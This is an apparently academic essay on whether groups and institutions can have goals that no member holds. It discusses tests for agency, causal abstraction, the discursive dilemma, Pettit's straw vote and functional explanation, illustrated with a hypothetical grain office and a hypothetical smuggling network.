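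Adapting in this stronger sense requires little understanding. The council could add an instruction to reverse the direction of the price formula whenever the shortfall has grown since last month. With k at −5, the shortfall still rises from 40 to 60 in the first month. The clerks then post a price of 4, the farmers sell 60 days' worth, and the shortfall falls to 30 and then to 15. A clerk can follow this instruction by comparing two numbers, without knowing how farmers respond to prices. The office would still fail if the farmers became so responsive that every correction overshot by more than the original error, since reversing the formula would then make things worse. The office therefore counts as an agent for one range of changes and not for another, as people probably do too.

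### Other measures of goal-directedness

Several researchers instead measure how well assuming a goal explains a system's behaviour. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use a system's behaviour to infer how far it is a goal-directed agent. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how well assuming that a system maximises some utility predicts its behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues (2025) apply similar measures to large language models. These methods are closer to Dennett's approach than to the experiments on the mouse.

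Kenton and colleagues raise two difficulties for the 2018 proposal, which counts a system as an agent if a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour. First, if a system only ever chooses between left and right, its behaviour is too short to compress. Second, a method based only on what a system actually does may count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock does exactly what an agent that wanted to block the pipe would do. Such a method would have counted the grain office as an agent for as long as the farmers behaved normally.

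Each of these tests applies to one candidate at a time. If the clerks of the grain office noticed the empty store and lowered the price, the policy would adapt, but the clerks may have acted on a goal of their own, such as wanting bread. Kenton and colleagues' firm raises the same problem, since a manager presumably sets its price. To call the group the agent, an observer needs a way to get from a description of the members to a description of the whole. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that none of the earlier measures formally deals with a group whose members have different actions, information and incentives.

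### From many agents to one

Their framework describes a system in two layers. Object variables record what happens, such as the price in a given month and the amount of grain that farmers deliver. Mechanism variables record how each of these depends on the others, such as the price formula and the farmers' responsiveness k. The mechanisms can respond to one another, because a farmer's best policy may depend on the office's policy and vice versa. A solution of the model is a set of mutually consistent mechanisms. When every mechanism belongs to a rational player, this is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own policy.

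An agent is then a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function U. A context, c, is a setting of all the other mechanisms. What counts as rational is up to the investigator, but in the main version an agent has to make a best response, which is a policy s with the highest expected utility:

s ∈ arg max E[U | s′, c], taken over all available policies s′

The mechanism has to do this in every context. To be a non-trivial agent, it must also behave differently in at least two contexts.

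The grain office fails these conditions. Suppose its utility is higher the closer next month's stock is to 90 days. The best policy is then to add 1/k coins to the price for each day of shortfall, which is 0.2 when k is 5 and −0.2 when k is −5. The office adds 0.1 coins per day of shortfall whatever k is, so it is not an agent with this utility. It is an agent with a constant utility, as everything is, but it is a trivial agent because its formula never changes.

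The non-triviality condition doesn't fully rule out constant utilities. If the clerks changed the formula haphazardly whenever the farmers changed, the resulting behaviour would still be rational for a constant utility, and it would count as non-trivial because it differs between contexts. An investigator therefore has to propose a utility that some possible behaviour would contradict.

The step from members to group uses causal abstraction, which makes precise when a simple causal model is faithful to a detailed one. The investigator starts with a detailed model of the members and a simple model in which the group appears as one decision-maker. Each variable in the simple model stands for one or more variables in the detailed one, with no overlaps. A mapping τ (tau) translates what happens among the members into what happens at the level of the group, for example by turning a thousand votes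 into one decision. A second mapping, ω (omega), translates changes in the members' mechanisms into changes in the group's. If V stands for the detailed outcomes, V* for the simple ones, and y for a change to the members' mechanisms, the simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one when

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

for every change y that ω covers, and also when nobody changes anything. In other words, there are two ways to predict what the group will do after a change among its members. One can work through the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate the change first and work through the simple model. The two must give the same probabilities. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change that one could make among the members.

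On this account, a group is a collective agent if the decision-maker in a valid simple model of the group responds rationally to some utility. The group's goal need not resemble any member's goal. In machine learning, for example, an actor-critic system has two components. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and aims to predict accurately. The actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Neither component aims at the reward, yet together they choose whatever action leads to the highest expected reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the system could be described as either two agents or one. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a case with a single decision, that the model with one reward-seeking agent is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model.

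People could do the same. Suppose the grain office pays an inspector a bonus for accurate forecasts and a buyer a bonus for choosing the valley with the best forecast. The inspector gives the eastern valley a 0.8 probability of delivering its grain and the western valley 0.6, so the buyer chooses the east. After a flood, the inspector lowers the eastern figure to 0.3 and the buyer switches to the west. The office reliably seeks out the valley most likely to deliver, but neither employee has that goal, since the inspector doesn't mind which valley is chosen and the buyer cares only about the forecast figure.

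An individualist can reply that whoever devised the bonuses presumably wanted the grain, so the goal may be that person's. An individualist can also point out that the model of two self-interested employees predicts exactly the same purchases as the model of a single office. In this framework, the simple model counts as valid only if it agrees with the detailed one, so it can never be more accurate than a correct model of the members. But the simple model takes less computation, works when nobody knows the details, and can be used to answer questions such as how one country would react if another changed its policy. These advantages may be enough for an interpretationist who accepts simplicity as a kind of explanatory success, but not for one who wants the group's goals to predict something that the members' goals could not.

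Whether people form a collective agent depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents with identical utilities, each of which chooses 0 or 1. Both get 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent in control of both choices would pick 1 and 1. But two separate agents can also settle on 0 and 0, since neither gains by switching alone, much as no family could safely give up footbinding alone. The pair therefore doesn't behave as one agent would. If each instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick 1 and the pair qualifies as a collective agent.

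### A condition under which no group agent emerges

Jørgensen and colleagues also give a result in the other direction, Proposition 16, which rules out collective agency in certain systems. It applies when the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one and two further conditions hold. First, the translation τ must not merge different detailed situations into one in the information on which the supposed group agent acts (mathematically, τ must be injective there). Second, every member of the group must have an independent mechanism, which means that each follows the same policy in every context. Under these conditions, the group is at most a trivial agent.

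The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each context results from some change to the detailed model. The members follow the same policies after both changes, so they act the same way when given the same information. Since the translation keeps different situations distinct, the group's behaviour must be the same in both contexts. But a non-trivial agent would have to behave differently in at least two contexts.

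This is a serious obstacle for a system of people who follow fixed routines. A thousand clerks who each apply an unchanging formula can produce very complicated behaviour, but under these conditions the system they form can't revise its policy when its actions stop working.

The condition on translation matters because a careless description can make a system seem to adapt when it hasn't. Suppose the grain office raises its price by 0.1 for each day's worth of missing wheat and ignores barley, while an observer records only the total shortfall. The observer sees a price of 14 in a year when 40 days' worth of wheat is missing, and a price of 10 in a year when the same amount of barley is missing. The observer may conclude that the office changed its policy, even though the clerks followed the same rule in both years.

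The condition on fixed policies is less restrictive than it first appears, because people who obey fixed instructions can still form an adaptive whole if the instructions tell them when to change the rule. In the version of the office that reverses its formula when the shortfall grows, the clerks always follow the same written instructions, but the price formula they end up using depends on the farmers. If the model treats the settled formula as the mechanism, then that mechanism responds to its context and the proposition doesn't apply. The proposition excludes a group in which nothing, at the chosen level of description, responds to the effects of what the group does.

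### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To see whether approximate collective agency can be measured, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from some pollution by their own country, loses from too much of it, and loses from the world's total. If q is the country's pollution and Q the world total, the citizen's utility is

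aq − bq² − dQ²

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The simulation then lowers a for some citizens, as a tax or a public campaign might, and calculates the new equilibrium.

The simple model replaces the citizens with five countries. Each has a utility of the same form, with its own values A, B and D. If each country makes a best response to the others, it will pollute by

q = A/2B − (D/B) × Q

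so a country cuts back when the total rises. A neural network learned, from 1,000 simulated changes in citizens' preferences, how to translate such changes into new values for the countries. Jørgensen and colleagues tested it on 500 more. As a baseline, they used the forecast that pollution would stay at its original level.

They compared three ways of voting. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments between them make honesty worthwhile, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. In a median vote, the middle preference wins. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

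| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves was guaranteed, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the same form, so a country under this rule is a collective agent by construction, and the small remaining error comes from the network's training. The median vote is more interesting, because the mathematics didn't guarantee that a country using it would behave like a single agent. Under the random dictator rule, the reverse of Moen's ordinary dictator, a rational person is always in charge, but the person and the goals keep changing. Not all of the large errors under this rule are evidence against agency,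 because the outcome depends on a lottery whose result isn't given to the model. No forecast based only on the citizens' preferences could have been very accurate.

The baseline is also easy to beat. It ignores the change in preferences, so almost any model that took the change into account should have done better under the first two rules. Jørgensen and colleagues report no comparison with a harder baseline, such as a neural network that predicted pollution levels directly from the citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents. By the interpretationist standard, the low errors show that one can treat the countries as agents without going far wrong, but not whether doing so works better than the alternatives.

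The model also depends on assumptions that favour it. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that changes in the citizens' preferences would alter only the ratio A/B for each country, not D/B. They know this holds for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, but for the median vote they could only check that the predictions were good. The simulated citizens are perfectly rational and have utilities of a convenient shape. Jørgensen and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept, and it uses no data from real countries.

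A more important limit for institutions that nobody understands is that the models describe equilibria, in which all the policies have already settled. They don't describe how people reach an equilibrium, and some groups of learners cycle through policies without ever reaching one. The clerks, farmers and bakers of a real town would keep adjusting to each other, so an observer might have to watch for years before there was a settled policy to test.

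## Can a group hold coherent goals if no member keeps track of them?

The tests on the mouse and the grain office check for one goal at a time, but organisations usually pursue several, which may conflict. A university might recruit students despite every obstacle and just as persistently refuse to hire anyone to teach them. Each policy looks like the work of an agent, but together they make it hard to say what the university is trying to do.

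Pettit argued in 2007 that human groups aren't coherent by nature, and that group agents are "made, not born". An animal's beliefs and desires mostly fit together because it evolved that way. A committee or company has no such built-in coherence, so its members have to look for contradictions and remove them. If he is right, a system of institutions can't be an agent when nobody keeps track of what it is committed to as a whole, even if its parts work well.

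### Three votes and a contradiction

Pettit's argument starts from a group of three people who vote on connected questions. He uses the letters p, q and r, but they could stand for proposals before a university's governors:

- p: The university should admit more students.
- q: The university should keep its classes at their present size.
- r: The university should hire no more teachers.

All three governors know that the university can't do all of this at once, and each would give up a different part. Ahmed doesn't want more students, Brown would accept larger classes, and Clark would hire teachers.

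| | p | q | r | p and q and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | no | yes | yes | no |
| Brown | yes | no | yes | no |
| Clark | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Three governors can all reject a package of proposals even though each proposal in it passes by two votes to one. The group's decisions are then inconsistent, although no governor has contradicted himself. A group that follows the majority on each question therefore can't be sure of being consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

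If the governors vote on all three proposals in one evening, somebody will probably notice that the results conflict. But suppose three committees, each split in the same way, settle the questions in different months, and nobody compares the minutes. In September the new students arrive but no new teachers do, so the classes grow. The university ends up with Brown's policy, although the only vote on class sizes went against it.

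*What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan 2017) gives a similar example from the US Supreme Court in 1949. Congress had allowed residents of Washington, D.C. to bring certain lawsuits in the federal courts. Five of the nine justices upheld the law, three on one ground and two on another, but a majority of the Court rejected each ground. Justice Frankfurter, who dissented, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

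### Other voting rules

A better voting rule might seem to be the remedy. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when a group has to judge connected propositions, such as p, q and "p and q":

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: every member counts equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions.
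- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.
- Complete and consistent output: the group accepts either a proposition or its negation in every case, and it never contradicts itself.

The governors' opinions are enough to show why, even without r. Clark accepts both p and q, Brown accepts only p, and Ahmed accepts only q. Given anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many governors accept it. If two are enough, the group accepts both p and q, but it also accepts that the university shouldn't do both, because Ahmed and Brown think so. If two are not enough, the group can't accept p, so for completeness it has to accept not-p, which only Ahmed supports. One supporter must therefore be enough, so the group also accepts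 "p and q", because Clark supports it. The group contradicts itself in both cases, and List and Pettit's theorem covers larger groups too.

Preferences cause the same trouble, which matters because goals are more like preferences than judgements. Suppose the governors receive a bequest that could pay for a library, scholarships or a gym. Ahmed ranks them in that order. Brown prefers scholarships, then the gym, then the library, and Clark prefers the gym, then the library, then scholarships. One majority prefers the library to scholarships, another prefers scholarships to the gym, and another prefers the gym to the library. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A board that acted on these majority preferences would pay to swap its library plan for a gym, pay again to swap the gym for scholarships, and pay a third time to get the library back.

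In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a rule compares each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair, and places one option above another whenever every member does. With three or more options, the rule will sometimes fail to produce a coherent ranking unless one member dictates the result.

### Consistency without a monitor

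A group can avoid contradictions by giving up one of List and Pettit's conditions, and some ways of doing this don't require anyone to keep track of all the group's positions.

The members' views may happen to align. If the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, the majority will always agree with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. But List and Pettit see no good reason to expect this alignment, even in a panel of experts. The group's goals would also be those of the member in the middle, so an individualist would have nothing more to explain.

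A group can also avoid contradicting itself by requiring very large majorities. If there are k propositions, it is enough to accept only those that more than (k − 1)/k of the members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one of the accepted propositions, so fewer than all of them reject at least one. Somebody must therefore accept every proposition that the group accepts, and if each member is consistent, the group is too. The governors have four propositions, counting the package, so each would need more than three-quarters of the votes, which means all three governors. They would agree that the university shouldn't do everything at once and decide nothing else, so the group would be consistent but would have almost no goals.

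Pettit pays more attention to a rule under which the group votes on each question as it comes up, unless its earlier judgements already imply an answer, in which case it adopts that answer without a vote. Suppose the governors first agree that they can't have all three policies. If they then vote on p and q, both pass, so they must reject r and hire teachers. If they vote on q and r first, they must reject p, and the university can't grow. If they vote on r and p first, they must reject q, and the classes get bigger. The group is consistent every time, but the order of the votes determines which governor gets his way.

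Following this rule requires a record of past decisions and somebody to work out whether those decisions settle the next question. A secretary could do this without having any opinion about what the university should do or ever choosing between its commitments. Sometimes not even a secretary is needed. If three committees spend from one bank account that can't be overdrawn, the first two buy what they like and the third can spend only what is left. Their spending stays within the total even though no committee knows what the others bought.

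Pettit rejects the rule because the result depends on the order of the questions and because the group can't respond properly to evidence. Suppose the governors have accepted that applications will rise, and that if they do, fees will pay for a new residence. They are then committed to the view that fees will pay for it. If the accounts later show that fees will fall far short, a sensible person would reconsider one of the earlier judgements, but the rule prevents the governors from doing so, even if all of them now think the conclusion is false.

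The complaint about order seems to show only that such a group would be a poor agent. People's goals also depend on which opportunities they meet first. The complaint about evidence is more serious, because an agent's representations have to vary with the world. But a mechanical rule can leave some room for evidence. If every decision lapsed after five years and the governors started afresh, they would eventually correct the mistake about fees without anyone needing to notice it. Like the grain office with its instruction to reverse the formula, this group would cope with some changes but not others.

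### The straw vote

Pettit's preferred remedy is a straw vote, a provisional vote that the group may later overturn. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes the procedure in five steps. The members vote on an issue and check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes. If it is, they adopt it for the time being. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict and reject at least one of them.

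When the governors reach r, the check shows that p, q and r are inconsistent, although any two of them are compatible. They can drop r or reconsider p or q. If the latest figures show that fewer people are applying, the governors can abandon the plan to grow, even though they voted for it first. If nobody will give way, they fail to form an agent and may have to dissolve the group.

The check can't be part of an ordinary vote, because each vote is fine on its own. Two of the three governors want to hire no more teachers, which looks suspicious only to someone who remembers the results of the other two votes. Pettit's group is a self-governing system, in which some parts monitor the whole and correct it. A flock of birds looking for food, by contrast, is a self-organising system, in which order results from parts that respond only to local conditions. Each bird may move towards any food it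 detects while staying near its neighbours, without needing to know where the flock is heading.

A committee could do the monitoring for the members, either sending inconsistencies back to them or, if given the power, resolving them itself. It could also draw up a list of consistent packages in advance and let the members choose. The governors would have seven to choose from, since only one of the eight possible combinations is ruled out. The committee would have to know what the university has decided, but it wouldn't have to understand how the university recruits students or pays its staff. Pettit's remedy is therefore compatible with partial knowledge, but not with the "no tracking" condition.

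It is unclear how far anybody could carry out this check in a large system. Thirty yes-or-no commitments have more than a billion possible combinations, and a government has far more than thirty. In practice, a monitor will mostly catch contradictions that have already caused trouble. This needn't refute Pettit, who requires only that an agent be reliable in normal circumstances, but it leaves open how much inconsistency a group can overlook before it stops being an agent.

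The philosopher Leo Townsend asks who makes group agents, if they are made. Pettit rejects what he calls animation theory, a view he traces to Hegel's influence, in which a transcendent force turns a group into a single agent. That seems to leave the members as the makers, but then their own intentions may explain the group's coherence. Townsend doubts that Pettit can keep group agents free of mystery and still use them to explain anything that the members' intentions don't.

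### Members who can see the whole

Moen develops this worry in his argument about strategic voting. Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to give a lecturer a permanent post, and everyone agrees that she should get it only if she is good at both research and teaching. One member thinks she is good at both, another only at research, and the third only at teaching. So a majority thinks she is good at research and a majority thinks she is good at teaching, but a majority also opposes giving her the post.

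She gets the post if the committee votes on the two reasons and lets the conclusion follow, but not if it votes directly on the appointment. List and Pettit take such cases as evidence that a group has a mind of its own, because the same opinions lead to different decisions under different procedures.

Moen replies that strategic voting removes this difference. If the members care mainly about the appointment, the second member will vote against her research and the third against her teaching, whatever they really think, and she will lose under either procedure. If they care mainly about having the committee endorse their views on research and teaching, the same two will vote for the appointment so that the decision fits those views, and she will win under either procedure. The members' priorities determine the result, and the committee never has a contradiction to repair. Moen also treats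 the discussion after a straw vote as bargaining among individuals, and concludes that group agents are fictions.

Moen's committees are hypothetical, and his argument works only if members know roughly how the others will vote. List and Pettit hope that people will vote honestly if their colleagues approve of honesty. Moen doubts this, because a majority that benefits from a tactical vote is unlikely to disapprove of it. Neither side offers figures on how often real committee members vote against their opinions.

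The objection applies best to the groups that Pettit's remedy is meant for. To repair contradictions, members have to see how the questions are connected, and anyone who sees the connections can also exploit them. Giving the task to a separate committee only changes who can do this. The objection is much weaker when nobody tracks the whole, but then the members can't repair contradictions either. Pettit accepts that members "remain ultimately in charge" and doesn't think that this counts against group agency. He argues that the group's final view need not match the majority on every issue, since at least one majority has to lose. This distinguishes the group's view from a tally of opinions, but it doesn't show that the discussion among the members leaves anything unexplained.

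### Decisions by rule

Flanagan accepts the theorem but draws a different conclusion. List and Pettit assume that group intentions are rational and infer that some don't follow from the members' attitudes by a rule. Flanagan argues that all group intentions must follow by a rule, since otherwise nobody could find out what a group intends, and infers that some aren't fully rational.

His argument depends on a person being able to report her own intentions, which a group can't do. If a woman tells us what she intends, we can believe her without knowing anything about her neurons. A group's spokesperson has to learn the group's intentions from somewhere, and there is no first-hand report to learn them from. To know what a court has decided, we need to know how the judges voted and that five votes out of nine are enough.

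Flanagan also points out that the straw vote, as List and Pettit describe it, is itself a rule, and that courts don't use it when their majorities conflict. The straw vote can fail when a group has three ways to remove a contradiction, because majorities may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, as with the governors' bequest.

He doesn't think group intentions can be completely irrational. A group that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would have no intention at all. But a group's intention need not fit its beliefs. For example, people readily say that the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1949, although a majority of the justices rejected each argument for doing so.

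On Flanagan's view, a group can have intentions without anyone checking them against its beliefs. But such a group is less like an agent. The representations inside Pettit's robot guide its arm, whereas in 1949 the majority's beliefs about the law did not guide the Court to its decision. Flanagan's view also makes it harder to attribute goals to a system that nobody understands, because people can't use a rule that none of them knows. Such a system may still have goals, since experimenters can find out what mice want by moving the cheese, even though mice can't tell them. Flanagan says that behaviour may reveal anger but not a decision to offer a particular contract, so his argument is stronger for detailed decisions than for a simple standing goal such as keeping a store full.

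French had made rules central to his account of corporate agency in 1979. He called a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules its internal decision structure. Under such rules, a large purchase might count as the company's own act if the finance director recommends it and the board approves it. A clerk could confirm this from the signatures without having an opinion on the purchase or knowing what else the company has decided.

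French's basis for agency therefore still holds when nobody keeps track of the whole. But with the same signatures, a company could approve a new factory in spring and the sale of its site in autumn. The structure makes both decisions the company's own but doesn't reconcile them. Pettit regards French's structure as broadly the same as the organisational structure in his own theory, but he also requires a way to remove inconsistencies. A company could write one into its rules, but whoever applied it would then be keeping track of the whole.

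### Ants, birds and clerks

The theorem allows for many agents that nobody monitors, because it applies only when questions are connected, and a simple agent may have just one goal. The grain office only had to keep a store full, so it could not contradict itself. Larger systems can't avoid connected questions so easily, because their parts compete for the same money and staff.

The theorem also concerns groups that try to respond to what their members think, and many institutions don't. A tax official applies the rate in the statute whether or not she agrees with it, and nobody adds up the officials' opinions. Such a system may still work against itself, for instance if one ministry pays farmers to drain wetlands while another pays farmers to restore them. But this conflict comes from the rules, so better rules could remove it without anyone monitoring the officials' judgements.

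Pettit himself describes group agents that don't monitor themselves. Ant colonies and beehives, he writes, act for discernible goals much as a single animal does. They keep pursuing those goals when nest sites, food supplies and dangers change, although each insect follows a more or less mechanical program. So he can't think that every group agent needs somebody to track its commitments. "Made, not born" is a claim about human groups, and a colony is a kind of agent that doesn't reason about its own attitudes.

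Pettit assumes that people can't form a group agent the way insects do. People regard whatever they contribute to a group's purpose as their own action rather than a reflex, and others may blame them for it or ask for an excuse. He concludes that no mechanism forms people into a group agent without their knowledge. He thinks they must acquiesce, by playing their own parts and accepting that others play theirs.

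This acquiescence can be slight. A worker may join a company to avoid starvation and care only about his wages. But he has to foresee that his work contributes to what the company does, just as a climber foresees that she is risking her health even though she doesn't want to. He may understand the organisation badly, but he has to assume that its procedures are fairly reliable. Pettit thus allows for a great deal of ignorance, but not for the "no awareness" condition.

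The argument has a gap. A clerk stamps a form intentionally and can answer for it, but she may not know that the stamps of a thousand clerks together maintain some pattern. We can't infer from her responsibility for the stamp whether the pattern has a goal. Pettit would reply that she isn't a member of a group agent unless she foresees her contribution. That may be right about membership, but an agent can have parts that aren't members. Pettit calls a living body an organic agent because it consists of cells that aren't agents, and he allows that some organic agents, such as colonies, consist of parts that are agents themselves. He gives no separate reason why people could never be parts of an organic agent if something such as selection or a past designer had arranged their habits suitably.

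### A voice for the group

In Pettit's later work, human groups gain a voice by monitoring themselves. He takes the idea of a group voice from Thomas Hobbes, who thought a company of merchants could act as one by authorising a spokesperson to state its aims and tell members what to do. The spokesperson might direct everything personally, or leave most matters to routine and step in when something goes wrong. Since a spokesperson who decided everything would be a dictator, Pettit thinks a group should construct its voice through a procedure such as the straw vote.

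Such a voice creates the group's attitudes rather than describing ones it already has. When the board announces that a company will close a plant, and the staff are prepared to act on that, the announcement gives the company the intention to close it. A person who fails to do what she said she intended can plead that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. The company can't plead that it misread its mind, because its statement created the intention. It can also promise not to change its mind, which gives suppliers and workers a reason to rely on it.

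Pettit argued in 2014 that we recognise group agents by dealing with them as persons. When a passenger complains to an airline, accepts its promise of a refund and blames it when the money doesn't come, she is treating it as someone who can keep or break a promise. She can do this without a theory of how the airline reaches its decisions. Moen can reply that people might deal with a fiction in the same way, as long as some individuals behind it pay the refund.

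Pettit may be right about airlines, but he grants that an ant colony has goals even though it fails this test, since nobody can hold it to a promise. Dealing with a group as a person can reveal an agent that makes commitments, but when a system has no voice and we can't deal with it that way, we learn little about whether it has goals.

Pettit also accepts that a group can have attitudes its spokesperson has never declared. If a company accepts that demand will fall, and that it should cut production if demand falls, observers will expect it to cut production, because its members share an unspoken belief that this follows. Observers fill in such beliefs to make sense of what the group does, as they do with individual people. They could try the same with a system that has no spokesperson, but they could not ask anyone whether they were right.

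## Can selection or design give a group goals without its members knowing?

Pettit counts an ant colony as an agent, although no ant checks the colony's commitments. In 2007 he considered, and set aside, two ways in which people might similarly form a group agent without knowing it. Selection might preserve groups whose members happened to fit together, or a hidden organiser might plan the whole and give each person a small part. He and the philosopher David Schweikard had argued in 2006 that people who form a group agent act together to build a consistent centre of attitudes and action. It is hard to see how they could do that together without noticing.

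List and Pettit's 2011 book is less restrictive. According to Shussett's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Group Agency* (2024), they argue that a group agent can sometimes arise without any joint intention. They also mention terrorist cells, whose members may not know of each other's existence.

Pettit's general account of agency allows for both selection and design. He writes that an agent typically pursues its goals because selection or design has made it do so, or has made it follow procedures that identify its goals. He objects only to the idea that people could form an agent without knowing it, which may also mean rejecting the sociologist Émile Durkheim's suggestion that society coerces people subconsciously. Even if people like the form-stamping clerk could form an agent, we would still have to ask whether its goals were its own or those of whoever arranged it.

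### A hidden organiser

Suppose a woman wants banned books to reach a city. She hires drivers and shopkeepers who never meet, tells them that the crates contain machine parts, and mails each of them new instructions every week. When she dies, the instructions stop and the crates stay in the warehouse. The network was carrying out her goal and had none of its own.

She could have planned further ahead. Suppose she leaves a bank enough money to spend 400 coins a month, and tells it to pay a driver 10 coins for every crate that a shopkeeper signs for. The drivers choose their own roads. At the end of each month, the bank sends any leftover coins to an agency, which uses them to advertise for more drivers. In a normal month, 40 crates arrive and nothing is left over. A year after her death, the police close the main road and only 25 crates arrive. The agency receives 150 coins and hires men with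 boats, and soon 40 crates a month are arriving by river.

This network has a goal by Pettit's definition. The unspent money varies with the number of missing crates and guides the hiring, so it serves as a representation. The network also restores the deliveries by a new means. No member aims for 40 crates a month. The drivers want their fees, the bank clerk follows a standing order, and the agency wants its commission.

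The dead woman's plan explains why the network exists, but the network can respond to a closed road and she no longer can. This counts against an individualist who says that the goal is still hers. Her goal and the network's also differ. If a thief replaced the books with bricks, she would have wanted to stop him, but the deliveries would continue because nothing in the network registers what is in the crates. The network's goal may not even be the arrival of crates. If the shopkeepers forged their receipts, the bank would spend all the money and the agency would hire nobody. That behaviour fits either a goal of delivering crates, pursued on false information, or a goal of collecting receipts.

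The network also can't change its method. If the police started answering the advertisements and arresting the drivers, the agency would just place more of them. Like the grain office with its fixed rule, the network fails Kenton and colleagues' stricter test.

Pettit describes strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach it. They all know they share this goal. But Pettit doesn't count them as a group agent, because nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. In his terms, the group has a plan but no plan for making plans. The smuggling network is almost the reverse, since its members lack the shared knowledge but it has something like a plan for making plans, at least for the troubles its founder foresaw.

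Real clandestine groups are harder to interpret. Shussett reports that List and Pettit place groups on a continuum, from a terrorist cell in which many members can authorize action to a dictatorship in which only one person can. A group at the dictatorial end should collapse when its leader dies, while one at the other end may survive. But survival wouldn't show that the group had a goal of its own, because members of such groups usually believe in the cause. To distinguish the group's goal from its members' goals, an observer would need a network whose members were as ignorant as the drivers.

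### Useful effects

Most institutions have no hidden organiser. When an unplanned institution does something useful, social scientists have often explained the institution by its usefulness. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended such functional explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He read Marx as holding that a society has its particular property relations because they help its productive powers grow, and that these relations give way when they begin to hold back that growth.

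An institution's effect comes after the institution, so it can't have produced it. Cohen's solution was to explain the institution by a fact that holds beforehand, which is that the institution would have that effect if it existed. If institutions of a certain kind regularly appear where they would be useful, then their usefulness explains them. Cohen thought we could have good evidence for this without knowing how it came about. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals have useful organs because the organs are useful, though they didn't know about natural selection.

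The social theorist Jon Elster objected that the regularity might have another cause. Suppose that towns usually have a market hall if one would bring in trade. The halls' usefulness could explain why they exist, but perhaps most of these towns are on rivers, where a hall is useful and where rich merchants build halls to impress each other. The halls would then appear where they bring in trade, but their usefulness would not explain why they were built.

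Cohen could answer that a historian can check this by looking at river towns with no vain merchants, without first discovering how a hall's usefulness gets it built. That seems right when there are enough towns to compare. But Marx's claims are about a handful of economic systems, which allow few comparisons, so knowing the mechanism matters more.

Elster listed what a functional explanation has to establish. Let X be an institution, Y its effect and Z the group that benefits:

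- X causes Y.
- Y is good for Z.
- The people who produce X don't intend Y.
- The members of Z don't recognise that X causes Y.
- Y keeps X going, through a chain of causes that passes through Z.

The third and fourth conditions require ignorance, because if people keep an institution for the sake of its effect, their intentions explain it. Elster complained that sociologists tended to show that an institution had an unintended benefit and then take the last condition for granted. But he accepted that it could be met in principle, for example through competition between firms, where a rule of thumb could survive because it was profitable, although nobody in the firm knew why it worked.

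Hindriks and Guala offer a mechanism for the last condition that doesn't depend on firms or organisms dying out. They regard an institution as a set of rules that people have an incentive to follow as long as others do. In an example from their earlier work, two groups of herders treat a river bed as the boundary between their grazing lands. A herder who stays on his own side can graze his cattle without risking the fight that crossing might start. This benefit gives him a reason to follow the rule, and by following it he maintains the benefit for everyone else.

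This is a better explanation of why an institution persists than of why it began. Hindriks and Guala concede that they know of no satisfactory general account of how institutions emerge. They think cooperative benefits plausibly influence which institutions survive, and they point out that we can say what a heart is for without knowing its full history. Critics have replied that many cooperation problems remain unsolved and that many existing solutions are bad. Hindriks and Guala say that bad solutions are consistent with their view, since an institution can benefit people enough to survive even if another would benefit them more. They leave the unsolved problems for another paper.

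The herders' rule has a function, but like footbinding it can persist without any goal beyond those of the people who follow it. Hindriks and Guala distinguish this kind of function from the values people use to judge and redesign an institution. If the herders decide that the old boundary is unfair and draw a new one, the purpose is their own and they know it.

They also cite the philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose definition of function covers both selection and design. In her account, a thing can have a function because it is a copy of earlier things that did the same job, and exists partly because they did it. It can also have a function because something else with that function produced it as a way to carry the function out. Selection therefore depends heavily on copying to give an institution even a function, and it isn't obvious what gets copied when one firm outlives another.

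### Survival among firms

Economists assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that managers don't know enough to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian accepted the objection and argued that economists didn't need the assumption. Firms that make a profit survive and the others close, whatever their managers are trying to do. An economist can therefore predict which kinds of firm will survive without knowing what anyone in them is thinking.

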